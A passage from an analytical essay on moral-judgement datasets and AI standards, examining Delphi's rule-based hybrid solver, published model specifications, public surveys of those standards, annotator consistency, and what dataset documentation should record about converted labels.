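The hybrid version of Delphi adds principles instead of examples. Given "shooting a bear to save your child", the system produces paraphrases and splits the description into "shooting a bear" and "save your child". Delphi judges the whole, the paraphrases and the parts. Another language model, COMET, generates likely causes and effects of the event, which the system uses to apply ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, including rules against killing, causing pain and deceiving.

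These judgements often conflict, so a solver chooses which to keep. It scores 3 points for keeping a Delphi verdict on the whole event or a paraphrase of it, and 1 point for keeping a verdict on part of the event or a judgement from a rule. It also scores 1 point for each conflicting pair from which it drops at least one judgement. The final verdict is the majority verdict among the judgements it keeps.

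Suppose Delphi outputs "it's okay" for genocide that creates jobs, and *k* rule-based judgements conflict with that verdict. Keeping all the judgements scores 3 + *k*. Dropping Delphi's verdict scores 2*k*, with *k* for the judgements kept and *k* for the conflicts resolved, so dropping it scores higher once *k* reaches 4. One rule can supply several of those four judgements, because the developers implemented each rule in more than one way.

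Unlike Delphi alone, the solver lets users see which judgements it dropped and which rules those judgements conflicted with, and remove any rule they reject.

Part of the 2.0-point loss on the Norm Bank could be an improvement, because the test counts it as a mistake when a rule overturns a bad label. Asking people directly about the items on which the two versions differ would show how much of the loss this explains. The 3.7-point gain on difficult questions from the public is easier to interpret, since new annotators supplied the answer key.

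Jiang and colleagues also chose the solver's weights by their results on development examples. That makes sense for a system that predicts opinion, but it means the rules could override Delphi only about as much as doing so improved the score, so they are a weaker check on popular prejudice than they seem. The hybrid's verdicts could support claim 4 only if someone defended Gert's rules as correct. The developers explicitly don't, and Gert himself meant to describe the morality that thoughtful people already use.

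### Writing the standard down

Some chatbot developers now publish the principles they want their models to follow. OpenAI released the first version of its *Model Spec* in 2024. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) announced Anthropic's document, *Claude's Constitution*, which gives reasons as well as intentions and describes itself as the "final authority" on the company's vision for its Claude models. Both companies use their documents to guide training, but Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude to read, while OpenAI wrote its specification mainly for people.

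OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that even a very capable model needs a document like the Model Spec, because intelligence alone doesn't determine how to trade values off against each other. Anyone at the company can propose changes to the spec, and a group from several departments approves them.

When annotators apply a written standard, their labels support a claim outside the original four, such as "posting this breaks the forum's rules on harassment". If the standard is clear enough, other people can check this descriptive claim. We can conclude from the label that the post is wrong only if the standard is a good one, but critics can at least quote the sentence in it they object to.

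### Asking the public about the standard

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Without reading the *Model Spec*, each person ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained each ranking. A model then ranked the same replies according to the *Model Spec*, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political speech, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

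The 80% agreement with people is encouraging, but it's hard to know how much of it is due to the document. OpenAI points out that the ranking model had already been trained on data about human preferences, which might partly explain the result.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. This involved a label conversion much like Delphi's, because a participant who prefers one reply to another hasn't said what the general rule should be. OpenAI acknowledges that it would have to ask people about the proposed changes to be sure, which it didn't do. Participants also judged each reply on its own, without considering wider effects such as large-scale political manipulation. Public input of this kind can show developers where their standard is unpopular, but the developers still decide which objections to act on.

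### Applying the standard

People who accept the same standard may still apply it differently. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) tested this with detailed definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. The harassment definition was over 300 lines long. Three people, and three language models from different companies, used the definitions to label whether each of 392 conversations showed an intent to cause harm. The table gives the number of conversations per 1,000 on which each group of three was not unanimous.

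| Category | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

For non-violent crime, people disagreed on about 118 of the 392 conversations and the models on 33. For harassment, the models had hardly any advantage, since people disagreed on about 17 conversations and the models on about 15.

Berlin and Swanda examined the 91 cases in which most of the people disagreed with most of the models, and found two common faults in the human labels. Some annotators had put a conversation in a neighbouring category instead of judging whether it met the given definition. Others had reacted to alarming words, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without working through the rules. The second fault is a familiar risk with offensiveness ratings. But Berlin and Swanda were judging how well people followed the study's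 own standard, and three models can agree on a wrong reading.

When models from different companies disagree about a conversation, Berlin and Swanda look for the gap in the definition and a person decides how to fill it, for example by ruling on whether criticising a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment. This use of disagreement is more valuable than the scores, and writing down a ruling also shows where somebody made a choice. Berlin and Swanda also label intent separately from content, a distinction that Delphi's conversion of SBIC ignored.

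*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compared human preferences with written principles in two datasets used to train chatbots. The researchers took 21 principles from an earlier project with public input and had GPT-4o judge which of two replies each principle favoured. In 15% to 20% of the pairs, the principles conflicted, so a rater would have had to decide which mattered more. In other pairs, at least one principle favoured a reply and none favoured the alternative. Human raters still preferred the alternative in 28.9% of these pairs in one dataset and 14.4% in the other.

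Nobody had shown the raters the list of principles, so they weren't disobeying it. GPT-4o may also have misjudged what some principles implied. When GPT-4o itself chose between the replies, it went against the principles less than 1% of the time, but that mostly shows that its choices matched its own earlier judgements. The study does show that developers can't describe what a preference dataset teaches by attaching a list of principles to it afterwards. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) similarly concludes that the principles raters enforce can differ from the written ones.

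*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) distinguishes disagreement over whether a principle applies from disagreement over which reply it favours. The distinction is also useful for posts. Suppose a forum forbids "demeaning people because of their sex", and somebody posts the remark about not lowering standards to hire more women. One rater might think the rule doesn't cover opinions about hiring policy. Another might think it does, but that this remark isn't demeaning. Both would record "no violation", but a developer who wanted to clarify the rule would need to know each rater's reason.

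*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes supplementing written principles with human decisions about particular cases from different settings and cultures. These decisions would clarify vague words in the principles, much as court rulings clarify laws. But they are also labels, so developers would again have to choose whom to ask, what to ask them, and how much weight to give the majority.

### What dataset documentation should record

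A dataset's documentation should let a reader follow each label back to the question that someone answered. *Histoires Morales* (2025), a French dataset based on *Moral Stories*, includes a data statement with some of the necessary details. It records that the ten annotators were adult students who received course credits, that 80% had a graduate degree and that 80% studied computer science. For the history of the original stories, it refers readers to the statement for *Moral Stories*. Such a reference may be enough when the labels keep their original meaning. Converted labels need a fuller record, and for the SBIC items in the Norm Bank it would look something like this:

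| What to record | SBIC items in the Norm Bank |
|---|---|
| Source questions | Whether the post could offend anyone, and whether it has sexual content |
| What raters saw | The post and the name of the site |
| Who answered | Three workers per post, in the United States or Canada; 82% white, average age 36 |
| How the answers became one label | No published threshold or rule for "maybe" |
| Conversion rule | Offensive or lewd posts become "bad"; the class for other posts is unclear |
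| Who wrote the moral verdicts | The developers |
| Target claim | Saying or posting the text is bad |
| Check against direct moral answers | None reported |

The dataset should also keep each rater's original answers beside the converted label, so that later users can apply a different rule or undo the conversion. If raters saw a model's answer first, as they did for Delphi+, the documentation should record this. For labels based on a written standard, it should list the standard's version and who approved it. If a language model applied the standard, users also need the model's name, version and instructions, because another model might have applied the same wording differently.
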